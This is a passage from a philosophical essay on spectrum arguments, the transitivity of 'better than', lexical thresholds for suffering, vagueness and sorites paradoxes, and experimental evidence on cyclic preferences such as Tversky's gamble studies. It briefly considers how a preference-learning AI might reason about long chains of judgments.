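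Handfield also considers whether value might depend on which options are available. Temkin judges, with only two options available each time, that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A+ is at least as good as A. Each judgment concerns a different menu of options, so together they don't show that the ranking fails to be transitive on any one menu, such as the menu of all three. If value works this way, someone who collects answers to paired questions without recording the menus will see a violation of transitivity that may not exist. Chaining the answers would also be a mistake, since two answers from separate menus imply nothing about a third. Temkin regards this as a serious drawback, because people chain such answers all the time. A buyer can find the best of seven cars in six paired comparisons only if a car that loses once can be ruled out.

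The philosopher Oscar Horta defends the rival view in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) and suggests that the two standards people apply to pain contradict each other. Temkin denies this in his *Reply to Horta* (2014), arguing that neither standard applies to the other's cases. John may love Mary, and Mary may love Tim, without John loving Tim, and nobody finds this contradictory because love isn't transitive. The comparison shows that the judgments could all be true together, but people rely on "better than" to pick one option from a list, which they don't usually do with love.

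Horta also complains that giving up transitivity doesn't help anyone decide what to choose from the spectrum. Temkin largely agrees, but replies that a claim can be true and unhelpful. Handfield thinks the problem is more serious. He imagines a person who may choose freely from a list of twelve ordeals, from a month of excruciating torture at one end to many years of a mosquito bite at the other. If the ordeals form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so a rule to choose an option that no other beats gives no guidance. The person might as well pick at random, and could get the torture. Rachels and Temkin have said that a sensible person with cyclic preferences would refuse to keep paying for swaps that lead back to the start. But someone who picks torture at random has chosen very badly without paying for any swaps.

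### Conflicts that remain without transitivity

Pummer argues that rejecting transitivity doesn't remove the conflict. For each intensity on the list, either some length of it would be worse than two years of torture or no length would. Some length of torture would be, since three years are worse than two. By the third premise, no length of a hangnail would be. Because the list is finite, it must contain two neighbouring intensities where a long enough spell of the first pain is worse than two years of torture, but no spell of the second, slightly milder pain is, even one a billion times longer. This follows whether or not "worse than" is transitive. In the capped example above, those intensities are 0.9 and 0.81.

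Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* to intensity and thinks Tradeoffs was meant to rule it out. People accept Tradeoffs because they think enough extra duration can always make up for a slight difference in intensity. It would be strange if extra duration could do this when people compare two neighbouring pains, but not when they compare each of them with two years of torture. Someone who accepts that it can do so in both comparisons has to accept the hard conclusion, whether or not they accept transitivity. Pummer infers that the pain spectrum gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

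A defender of comparison-dependent value can answer that adding torture as a third option changes which factors matter. Pummer replies that even Temkin finds transitivity plausible in its own right, and that the principle linking the two kinds of comparison is plausible in the same way. This reply won't persuade someone already convinced that value depends on the comparison. But that person now has to accept a sudden change between two very similar pains, which the appeal to comparisons seemed to avoid.

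Nebel reaches a similar result by mixing pleasure and pain. He describes 26 lives, of which these are the first and the last:

- Life A has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony.
- Life Z has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

From each life to the next, the pleasure gets slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain gets slightly milder but lasts twice as long, so each life seems worse than the one before. But people who think that no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony, and that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as three years of ecstasy, should judge that A is bad overall and Z is good. Nebel adds his badness principle, that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. If A is bad, so is the second life, and after 25 applications so is Z. This argument doesn't assume transitivity either.

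Nebel concludes that those who accept the cycle must either give up the badness principle or say that nothing is good or bad, and he finds both absurd. His opponents will probably dispute the badness principle. If "bad" just means "worse than a neutral life", the principle is a special case of transitivity, with the neutral life as the third option. Nebel has another argument for the corresponding principle about goodness. He doubts that anyone could want one outcome, prefer a second outcome to it, and not want the second. He also considers whether the standard of comparison might shift along the series, so that no single standard yields a cycle. But all the judgments seem just as compelling from the fixed and neutral standpoint of someone deciding whether to create a person who will live one of the 26 lives.

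The philosopher Michael Huemer defends transitivity with an argument about bundles. Suppose four pains form a cycle, so that P2 is worse than P1, P3 is worse than P2, P4 is worse than P3, and P1 is worse than P4. Having both P2 and P4 is then worse than having both P1 and P3, since P2 is worse than P1 and P4 is worse than P3. But if the pains are paired differently, the bundle of P1 and P3 is worse, since P1 is worse than P4 and P3 is worse than P2. The two bundles can't each be worse than the other. Temkin could reply that the badness of a bundle need not follow from a comparison of its parts, but he would then have to give up another principle that people use every day.

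Huemer also holds that transitivity is true by definition, because "x is better than y" means that x has more goodness. Temkin grants that people may use the words that way, but he is interested in what there is most reason to prefer. He doesn't think the meaning of a phrase can settle how those reasons are structured.

### Where a step could fail

Anyone who keeps transitivity and still refuses to rank hangnails as worse than torture must dispute Tradeoffs. Pummer describes two main ways to do this and dislikes both.

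One is to say that extra duration eventually adds almost nothing, as in the capped formula. Pummer objects with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A coin toss determines whether you die at once or first suffer for 20 years. You are then offered different terms. If you would have died at once, you get to eat a candy bar first, but if you would have suffered for 20 years, you suffer for a trillion years instead. With the capped formula, 20 years at intensity 1 already reach all but about two billionths of the maximum badness. If the candy bar is worth more than that remainder, you should accept the new terms. The same problem arises if badness approaches the cap more slowly, because after some length of suffering, any further suffering will still add less badness than the candy bar is worth.

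The other way is to let a slight difference in intensity outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer considers this fanatical, but it avoids the candy bar problem because suffering at a constant intensity can get worse without limit as it lasts longer.

Handfield has a gentler proposal. He imagines a man, S, who compares the twelve ordeals one neighbouring pair at a time. At most points S prefers the shorter, more intense ordeal. But he can't decide between years of bad flu and a longer period of migraine, and he keeps whichever he already has, even when offered a small bonus to switch. The same thing happens with one other pair. Handfield suggests that these pairs are incomparable for S. The chain of "better than" then has two gaps, so S can prefer the mosquito bite to torture without violating transitivity.

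There must be two gaps because transitivity would close a single one. Suppose S's only gap were between flu and migraine, so that he could not decide between them. He would prefer migraine to the mosquito bite, the bite to torture, and torture to flu, so he would prefer migraine to flu after all. The drawback of two gaps is that, by the same kind of reasoning, S cannot rank any of the ordeals between them above or below either the torture or the bite. If the flu is one of those ordeals, he can't say that the mosquito bite is better than years of flu, which many people would find easy to say.

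Nebel doubts that incomparability is the right diagnosis. The usual examples of incomparability involve very different things, while neighbours on a spectrum are much alike. If neighbours are instead comparable but neither better, worse nor equal, the problem with his 26 lives returns. He thinks that when one of two comparable things is bad and the other isn't, the bad one must be worse. So if A is bad and the second life is roughly level with it, neither better nor worse, the second life must be bad too, and so on down to Z. Nebel suspects that spectrum arguments really fail for the same reason as sorites arguments, which is that they use vague words.

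### Harms that outrank any amount of others

Some philosophers welcome a threshold, holding that some harms are worse than any amount of certain lesser harms. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two relations between goods. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. The same distinction applies to harms. No Hangnails for Torture is a claim of the weak kind, since it concerns two years of torture and implies nothing about one second of it.

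In *Millian superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask whether a radical difference between the two ends of a series requires a radical difference between some pair of neighbours. It does for weak superiority. Suppose that for every amount of each pain, some amount of the next milder pain were at least as bad. By transitivity, some amount of hangnail would then be at least as bad as two years of torture. So if no amount of hangnail is that bad, and the pains are all comparable, there must be two neighbouring pains where some length of one is worse than any length of the other. Strong superiority, however, can hold between the ends of a series without holding between any two neighbours.

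This makes the required break less drastic than it may sound. In the capped example, two and a half years at intensity 1 are worse than any length of time at 0.9, but a single day at intensity 1 is not. A person can believe in such a break without thinking that a moment of slightly worse pain is worse than centuries of slightly milder pain.

A threshold is more convincing if something important changes there. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality: a variety of possible views*, the philosopher Justin Klocksiem places it between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, discusses a threshold at unbearable suffering, which is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. On that view, a single instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Whether a pain is bearable can depend on how long it has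 lasted and how strong it is. Vinding adds that bearability may come in degrees, so nobody has to name an exact point where it ends. Unbearability gives a better explanation of why the threshold matters than a bare number would, but it doesn't fully answer Pummer, because two pains on either side of a blurred boundary may still be very similar.

Vinding also shows how the wording of a spectrum can mislead. One sequence in the literature begins with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius, continues with 10 days at 490 degrees and 100 days at 480, and ends with 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees. People may agree that each stage is worse than the last. An hour at 50 degrees is uncomfortable, but a year of it could well become unbearable. Someone who pictures that year is judging a series in which the suffering is extreme throughout, so their agreement doesn't show what they think about any amount of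 mild discomfort.

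## Whether the chains break because value words are vague

Bearability may come in degrees, and so may much else that makes a life good or bad. Some philosophers think spectrum arguments go wrong because "better" and "worse" are vague, and that a long chain of small steps misleads people for the same reason the ancient paradox of the heap does.

### The heap of sand

Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, states this paradox, the sorites, with two premises.

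1. Initiation: ten billion grains of sand are a heap.
2. Tolerance: for any number n, if n grains are a heap, then n − 1 grains are a heap.

By Tolerance, 9,999,999,999 grains are a heap, and so are 9,999,999,998, and so on down to a single grain. The conclusion is false and Initiation is hard to deny, so most accounts of vagueness place the fault in Tolerance, though they differ on what the fault is.

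According to epistemicism, a heap has an exact minimum size, but nobody can know what it is. People believe Tolerance because they can't find the exception.

Supervaluationists think there are many admissible ways to make "heap" precise, such as requiring at least 100 grains, or at least 101. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. So it is true that some number of grains is the fewest that make a heap, since each way of making the word precise sets such a number, but it isn't true of any particular number that it is the fewest.

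Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. If "100 grains are a heap" is slightly truer than "99 grains are a heap", then "if 100 grains are a heap, so are 99" is nearly, but not fully, true. These small shortfalls from full truth add up over a long series of steps.

### The objection from form

A spectrum argument has a different form. "Heap" describes a single pile, while "worse than" compares two pains, and Rachels and Temkin connect their steps by transitivity, without a premise like Tolerance. Parfit added that each step in a sorites argument supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in his argument about populations makes things better. He therefore thought the objections to sorites arguments were irrelevant, and Rachels argued in much the same way.

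In *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) reconstructs a subtler objection of Temkin's, that spectrum arguments run in the wrong direction. Shrinking piles of sand get less and less like a heap, so it isn't very surprising that the last pile isn't a heap. But in a spectrum of pleasures, each option seems better than the one before, yet the last isn't better than the first.

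"Better than" may still be vague, as comparatives often are. Thomas gives the example of "hairier than", where it can be unclear whether half-detached hairs count, or how to weigh the number of hairs against their distribution.

Spectrum arguments are also easy to restate with a tolerance premise, as Pummer does for populations. Let X be ten billion people with excellent lives. Some larger population at the same level of welfare is better than X. The tolerance premise is that if some population at one level is better than X, then some population at the next level down is also better than X. Applying this premise repeatedly leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who accepts both Tradeoffs and transitivity must also accept the premise, so the original argument implicitly depends on it. Thomas shows that every spectrum argument contains a sorites-like argument of this kind.

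A chain's sorites-like form doesn't prove that it breaks because of vagueness. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Asgeirsson discusses, points out that mathematical induction also has a sorites-like structure and is sound.

Nebel finds a sorites argument in his 26 lives. The last life, which has three years of ecstasy, is not bad. If a life is not bad, the life before it, which seems better, is not bad either. So the first life, with its year of agony, is not bad. He attributes the appeal of the second premise to how people think about words that depend on several dimensions, such as "healthy". If a healthy person's blood sugar rises slightly while some other measure improves a great deal, the person still seems healthy. But blood sugar can keep rising by small amounts until no improvement elsewhere makes up for it. People assume that a small change on one dimension can't be decisive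 when there is a large change on another, and they overlook how small changes add up.

### A chain that breaks on the word "ecstatic"

Thomas constructs a spectrum argument that fails only because a word is vague. It uses 101 pleasures with intensities of 110, 109, and so on down to 10, each lasting twice as long as the one before. The first is ecstatic and the last is barely noticeable. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time.

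Each pleasure has a greater total than the one before, because it lasts twice as long and its intensity is lower by less than a tenth. It is also ecstatic for at least as long, unless the one-point drop in intensity makes it no longer ecstatic, and so small a drop never seems enough to do that. So each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, and since outdoing is transitive, the last should outdo the first. But the last pleasure is never ecstatic, so it cannot outdo the first, which is ecstatic throughout.

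This argument has all the features that Parfit, Rachels and Temkin emphasised. It compares options in pairs, relies on transitivity, and presents every step as an improvement. Yet the claim that every pleasure outdoes the one before is equivalent to the claim that if one pleasure is ecstatic, so is the next. That is a tolerance premise for "ecstatic", so whatever solves the ordinary sorites solves this argument too. The difference in form between spectrum arguments and the ordinary sorites therefore can't rule out vagueness as the explanation. Thomas doesn't claim that "better than" means "outdoes", or that vagueness explains every spectrum argument.

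The example also answers the objection about direction. Suppose that "ecstatic" has 100 admissible boundaries, one between each pleasure and the next. The pleasure after 10 steps outdoes the first on 90 of these boundaries, the pleasure after 50 steps on 50, and the last on none. The series gradually moves away from pleasures that outdo the first, although no pleasure outdoes the one after it.

Qizilbash (2005), in *Transitivity and Vagueness*, had already proposed something similar for "better than". James Griffin used "discontinuity" for cases where enough of one good outranks any amount of another, and John Broome had suggested giving up such claims to escape Temkin's examples. Qizilbash keeps both discontinuity and transitivity, arguing that discontinuity looks implausible only if one forgets that the place where it occurs may be vague.

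### Ninety-nine per cent sure of every step

In the pleasures example, each step holds on 99 of the 100 boundaries, but no single boundary makes all the steps hold. Thomas suggests that people find each step compelling because nearly true claims are hard to tell from true ones.

Similar arithmetic applies to a value learner that is unsure whether a person's local judgments are right. If it gives each of 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain holds can be anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on how the steps' failures are related. If the steps are independent, the chance is again only about 37 per cent. If exactly one step fails, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the chain is certain to break. If the steps all hold or all fail together, the chain has the same 99 per cent chance as a single step.

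The table shows the probability that every link holds, for chains of different lengths taken from the start of the series.

| Links in the chain | Steps fail independently | Exactly one of the 100 steps fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 |

For short chains, it hardly matters which assumption is right. The chance that at least one link fails is never more than the sum of each link's chance of failing, so a chain of five such links is at least 95 per cent credible however the failures are related. Thomas credits the philosopher Dorothy Edgington with a similar point about degrees of truth: a conclusion from a few nearly true premises is nearly true. So people can safely chain preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa even if all their value words are vague.

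Learning that a long chain is broken gives little information about which step fails. Suppose a chain has 100 independent steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is 0.634. If the end-to-end judgment then makes the learner certain that at least one step fails, the chance that any particular step fails rises only to 0.01/0.634, or about 1.6 per cent. Someone who defends every local judgment when asked about it, and still rejects the conclusion, may therefore be assigning sensible probabilities.

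### What a learner may infer

If the learner trusts the end-to-end judgment that x₀ is better than x₁₀₀, then on all three accounts of vagueness it should not derive the opposite preference. The accounts differ in what else it may conclude.

If epistemicism is right, there is one correct ranking, and the learner can spread its probability over the places where the chain might break. Asking the person more questions won't reveal the exact place, because nobody can know it.

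A supervaluationist learner would keep a set of admissible rankings and accept only what is true on all of them. It could still do some chaining. Suppose the chain could break only at one of the middle 20 steps. The first 40 steps then hold on every ranking, so the learner can conclude that x₄₀ is better than x₀. It cannot add the next step, which fails on one ranking in 20.

If each link in a chain were true to some degree, the learner could add up how far the links fall short of full truth and stop once the total became too large. A degree of 0.5 would leave no hidden fact to find out, so it would not be a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. This is a problem for methods that assume there is always a value to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a survey, found that 90 per cent of the papers it examined treat values as measurable and that 82 per cent use preferences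 as a stand-in for values.

The learner also has to interpret hesitation. When Kay can't rank her beach holiday against her painting course, she may not know which is better, there may be no settled answer, or it may be settled that neither is better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data alone can't distinguish possible explanations of such a choice. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that apparent incommensurability may just be vagueness about which option is better, and that this explains most of its puzzling features.

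Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a rival explanation in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They consider all the preference orderings that a person could fittingly have. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all of them, and "almost better" if it ranks higher in nearly all. They suggest that Einstein was a greater genius than the minor composer Salieri, but that the comparison is less clear with Schumann and even less clear with Chopin and Bach. On this account, "better" is transitive but "almost better" is not, so each option in a series can be almost better than the one before while the last is worse than the first.

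Each step can hold in 99 of 100 orderings, just as with vague boundaries. But here neighbouring options are definitely incommensurable, and a person who prefers either one makes no mistake. A learner would then have reason to ask which permissible ordering the person has, instead of looking for the correct one.

Thomas asks anyone who says only that some neighbouring options are incommensurable why people are tempted to call the later option better and never the earlier one. Both explanations help here, because people would feel this temptation if the later option were almost better, or if it were nearly true that it is better.

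### Where the diagnosis fails to convince

In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) accept that either vagueness or incommensurability can block a spectrum argument. But they argue that when the two ends of the spectrum differ radically in value, the indeterminacy or incommensurability between neighbouring items must be radical too.

A chain with a single broken step shows how severe this can be. Suppose that every option has a place in one ranking, that x₀ is better than x₁₀₀, and that only the step from x₃₀ to x₃₁ fails. The steps before the break make x₃₀ the best of the first 31 options, and the steps after it make x₃₁ the worst of the rest. Since x₀ is better than x₁₀₀, the full ranking is

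x₃₀ ≻ x₂₉ ≻ … ≻ x₀ ≻ x₁₀₀ ≻ x₉₉ ≻ … ≻ x₃₁.

The options on either side of the break are the best and worst in the series. If the break could be anywhere, every step might be either a slight improvement or a fall from the best option to the worst. So a 99 per cent chance that a step makes things better may not be enough reason to take it. If many steps failed, each fall could be smaller, but then the steps would no longer all be 99 per cent credible.

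Pummer denies that this kind of break is like the boundary of a heap. Once we know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same pile, and little depends on which we use. But whether one population is better than another seems to be a further question with a yes-or-no answer. He compares it to consciousness. As a patient goes under anaesthetic, it may be hard to say when consciousness ends, but at every moment the patient seems to have either some experience or none. He allows that the answer could be unsettled, as it may be unsettled today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but yes and no would still correspond to two different ways for things to be.

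This is a serious difficulty for the comparison with "outdoes". We can easily accept that "outdoes" has an arbitrary boundary, because the relation is invented and hardly anyone cares whether one pleasure outdoes another. An arbitrary boundary is harder to accept when it determines which of two pains a person should choose.

Pummer also thinks that vagueness doesn't make hypersensitivity, the sudden effect of a slight difference in intensity, any less strange. If a hundred worlds were alike in every natural respect, it would be implausible that 99 were very good and one was not good at all. Saying that it is indeterminate which one is the exception would make this less arbitrary but no less implausible. A heap doesn't raise the same problem, because adding a vast amount of sand to a thin, flat layer may not make it any more of a heap. But making a pain vastly longer seems to make it vastly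 worse, so it is puzzling if a slight drop in intensity can cancel the whole effect.

According to Asgeirsson, the arguments of Quinn and Temkin aren't sorites arguments, because each step has its own support. As a heap shrinks, the reasons for calling it a heap run out, and the argument then rests only on Tolerance. But the reason to take another $10,000, or to prefer the shorter pain, is just as available late in the series as at the start. Asgeirsson tests this with a logic developed by the philosopher Elia Zardini, in which inferences that are valid one at a time need not be valid when chained together. The logic blocks the heap argument but not Quinn's or Temkin's. However, independent support for each step doesn't guarantee that the whole chain holds. Even if each step is 99 per cent credible, the probability that all the steps hold may be 0.366 or less. Asgeirsson's objection succeeds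 only if the support is strong enough to establish every step, which defenders of the vagueness view deny.

Thomas mentions two other objections to the diagnosis. First, some philosophers doubt that "better" can be vague in the required way. Miriam Schoenfield argues that if there are robust moral facts, moral vagueness must lie in the world and not just in language or knowledge, and many philosophers find vagueness in the world hard to accept. Thomas replies that moral vagueness seems commonplace with or without spectrum arguments. Second, people might find Tradeoffs compelling for a different psychological reason than they find the steps about ecstatic pleasure compelling. Thomas considers this one of the more promising objections.

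Vagueness can't show that the end-to-end judgment is right. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, the hard conclusion is true however vague "torture" and "hangnail" are. Thomas assumes for the sake of discussion that such conclusions are untenable. Nebel is open to the possibility that enough mild discomfort would be worse than any given period of agony, though he finds this hard to accept.

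The self-torturer's dial doesn't fit the picture of a hundred nearly true steps very well. Thomas reports a referee's point that this picture conflicts with a single peak of value. Suppose the man's welfare rises steadily to a peak somewhere on the dial and then steadily falls, as in Elson's model, and that he is worse off at 1,000 than at 0. Wherever the peak is, the last step must then make him worse off, because otherwise his welfare would have risen all the way to 1,000. The location of the peak may well be vague, but the judgment that 1,000 is better than 999 is plainly false, so its appeal can't come from being nearly true.

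## How people compare similar options, and whether their choices cycle

The way people compare options might explain why the last step on the self-torturer's dial looks attractive, though vagueness may not. Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute Alice's choices on the dial to a shortcut called similarity-based choice. They borrow a three-stage description of it from the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

1. Look for dominance. If one option is better on both dimensions, choose it.
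2. Look for similarity. If the options are similar on only one dimension, ignore it and choose the option that is better on the other.
3. If neither stage settles the choice, use some other rule.

Suppose an employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience. X scores (2, 6), Y scores (3, 4) and Z scores (4, 2). The employer treats scores within one point of each other as similar, and at the third stage she picks the more intelligent applicant.

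- **X against Y.** Neither is better on both dimensions. Their intelligence scores are one point apart, so the employer ignores intelligence and picks X, who has more experience.
- **Y against Z.** The gaps are the same, so the employer picks Y.
- **Z against X.** They are two points apart on intelligence and four on experience, so they are similar on neither. At the third stage the employer picks Z.

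The employer's preferences now form a cycle, and Handfield's invented relation "ertnog" cycles for the same reason. Alice finds neighbouring notches similar in pain but not in money, so she chooses between them by money. Pain affects her choice only when she compares notches that are far apart.

The shortcut is often sensible. If intelligence tests are unreliable, an employer has good reason to ignore a small gap in scores. Comparing pain with pain and money with money is also easier than working out how much money a given pain is worth. And most everyday situations don't expose the shortcut's weakness.

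People can also get into a cycle without ignoring anything. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes someone who compares two options one dimension at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. Such a person prefers X to Y when

φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) > 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are X's scores and each function φ turns a difference into an advantage or disadvantage. Suppose a lead of d points in intelligence counts for d², while a lead of d points in experience counts for 0.75d. X's lead over Y in experience then counts for 1.5 and Y's lead in intelligence for 1, so X wins, and Y beats Z in the same way. But Z's lead over X in intelligence counts for 4 and X's lead in experience for only 3, so Z beats X. Tversky proved that when options have three or more dimensions, this method guarantees transitivity only if every φ is linear, which means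 that doubling a difference doubles its weight. With two dimensions, the two functions must have the same shape apart from a change of scale.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky looked for such cycles with five gambles, each of which paid either a fixed sum or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
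| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the payoffs as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He expected some people to choose by payoff when two gambles had similar chances of winning, and by the chance of winning when those chances were far apart.

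Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose in this way, favouring the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferring e to a. Someone with the ranking c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b would also have qualified, so selection didn't require a cycle. The eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers, and after each session the students played one of their chosen gambles for money.

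The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. But the same participant chose e over a in 17 of 20 trials, the opposite of what chaining the four preferences would suggest. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky had predicted.

The size of the steps affected how many people showed the pattern. Tversky gave 36 other students the neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair from three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 students met his criterion. Only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he kept the original probabilities but cut the payoff steps from 25 cents to 10. The pattern was most common when one difference was hard to see and the other was easy to see and large enough to matter, as on Quinn's dial.

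In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to compare college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Thirty-six students compared a series of ten applicants, and 15 of the students mostly ignored small differences in ability but followed large ones. Tversky estimated how large a difference in ability had to be before each of the 15 followed it, then gave them five new applicants with ability scores spaced to fit these estimates. About 31 per cent of the triples in their answers were cyclic. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20 per cent, and a model in which people ignore small differences in ability predicted 30 per cent.

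None of the 15 participants had noticed that their preferences were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it and asked to see the record. One said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Voorhoeve and Binmore cite this remark as the typical reaction to support their view that people would revise such preferences. But Tversky quotes only one person who said it, and that person called the shortcut "a reasonable way to make choices" when Tversky explained it. In the first experiment, a participant said he went by payoff when gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." These reactions suggest that people value transitivity and are also comfortable with a method that breaks it, but don't show which they would give up.

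### Cycles in the data without a cyclic person

People don't always make the same choice when they compare two close options repeatedly. Tversky therefore counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. His test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that anyone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. But people can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) write that the difficulty of telling true violations from random errors has frustrated research on transitivity.

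Errors alone can produce cycles. Suppose someone has the fixed ranking x ≻ y ≻ z but answers any question wrongly one time in ten. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle 9 per cent of the time. Asking about each pair many times and taking the majority answer reduces this problem, but when the options are close, the majority may still be wrong by chance.

A person's preferences may also change. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who meets his adviser three days a week. Each time, he offers her two of three buildings, A, B and C, and she picks the one closer to where she has just been teaching. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She therefore fails Tversky's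 test, even though her preferences are transitive on any given day.

If three people each permanently held one of these rankings, pooling their answers would produce the same cycle. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) point out that this problem affects the earliest systematic evidence of cycles, a 1954 study in which people chose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The cycles in that study appeared only in the combined answers.

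Regenwetter and colleagues use a test that allows for changing preferences. Let P(x, y) be the proportion of trials on which someone chooses x over y. If the person has a transitive ranking on every trial, then whenever they rank x above y and y above z, they also rank x above z. The first two must happen together at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the time, so

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. The adviser satisfies it exactly, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, would violate it but still pass Tversky's test.

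When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six violated the inequality, but only one violation was clearly larger than chance could explain, and another was borderline. They also tested 107 sets of pooled answers from other studies and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. Pooling can hide cycles as well as create them, so these 107 results are weak evidence about individuals.

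They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was an updated version of Tversky's, another had gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only 2 of the 54 tests (one per student for each set) showed a significant violation, no more than expected by chance. However, both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so that student may really have had cyclic preferences.

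Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. But passing their test isn't evidence that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone with a fixed cycle, x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, who answers wrongly a third of the time would make each choice as often as the adviser does, and so would also pass. A person with transitive preferences can also fail the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who always prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time on the first two pairs and 25 per cent of the time on the third. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so this person fails.

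### Repeating the questions

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum uses true-and-error models to separate errors from preferences. In these models, a person's real preferences may change between sessions but stay fixed within a session. If someone gives two different answers to the same question in one session, at least one must be an error, so researchers can estimate how often people make mistakes by repeating questions.

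Repetition also makes accidental cycles easier to recognise. If people make errors in one choice out of ten, someone with the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z would give the same cycle twice in a session less than 1 per cent of the time, while someone whose real preferences formed a cycle would do so about 53 per cent of the time.

Birnbaum applied a model of this kind to an experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that most participants were consistent with transitivity, but 7 of the 22 showed evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Butler and Pogrebna had modelled their gambles on "nontransitive dice", a set in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. A person who always picks the option more likely to win will therefore choose in a cycle. The experiment is good evidence that some people's preferences really do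 cycle, but not that small steps cause the cycles.

### Ignoring small differences or weighing them

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, return to the question of small steps. They reanalysed Tversky's gamble experiment and four later studies that used versions of his five gambles, with usable data from 90 people. They compared two kinds of model that allow cycles. In the threshold model, a person's strength of preference stays the same until two gambles are a certain number of steps apart, and then jumps to a new value. In the additive difference model, it changes steadily with distance:

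strength of preference for the higher payoff = a₀ + a₁d,

where d is the number of steps between the gambles, from 1 to 4. A standard S-shaped curve, the logistic function, converts this strength into a probability of choosing the higher payoff. For Tversky's first participant, the best-fitting values are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98, so the preference switches from payoff to probability at about 2.6 steps.

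| Steps apart | How often the first participant chose the higher payoff | Additive difference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

With a corrected statistical method, Ranyard and colleagues found that three of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, whereas Tversky had reported five. They also used Bayes factors, which compare how well different models predict the same data, and found that a model with cyclic majority preferences did best for 41 of the 90 people. Tversky and one of the later researchers had selected 13 of the 90 because they seemed likely to cycle. Without those 13, the cyclic model did best for 31 of 77 people, or about 40 per cent.

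Changing preferences could still explain some of these cases. For 15 of the 41, the best model breaks weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequality, as the adviser's choices do. For the other 26, it breaks both.

The tendency to cycle also carried over from one set of choices to another. In four of the studies, a pretest or another set of choices could be used to predict who would cycle in the main test. Of the 29 people predicted to cycle, 20 made choices that strongly supported a cyclic model. In the two studies that also tested everyone else, only 5 of the remaining 31 people did. Random errors would be unlikely to produce such a large difference.

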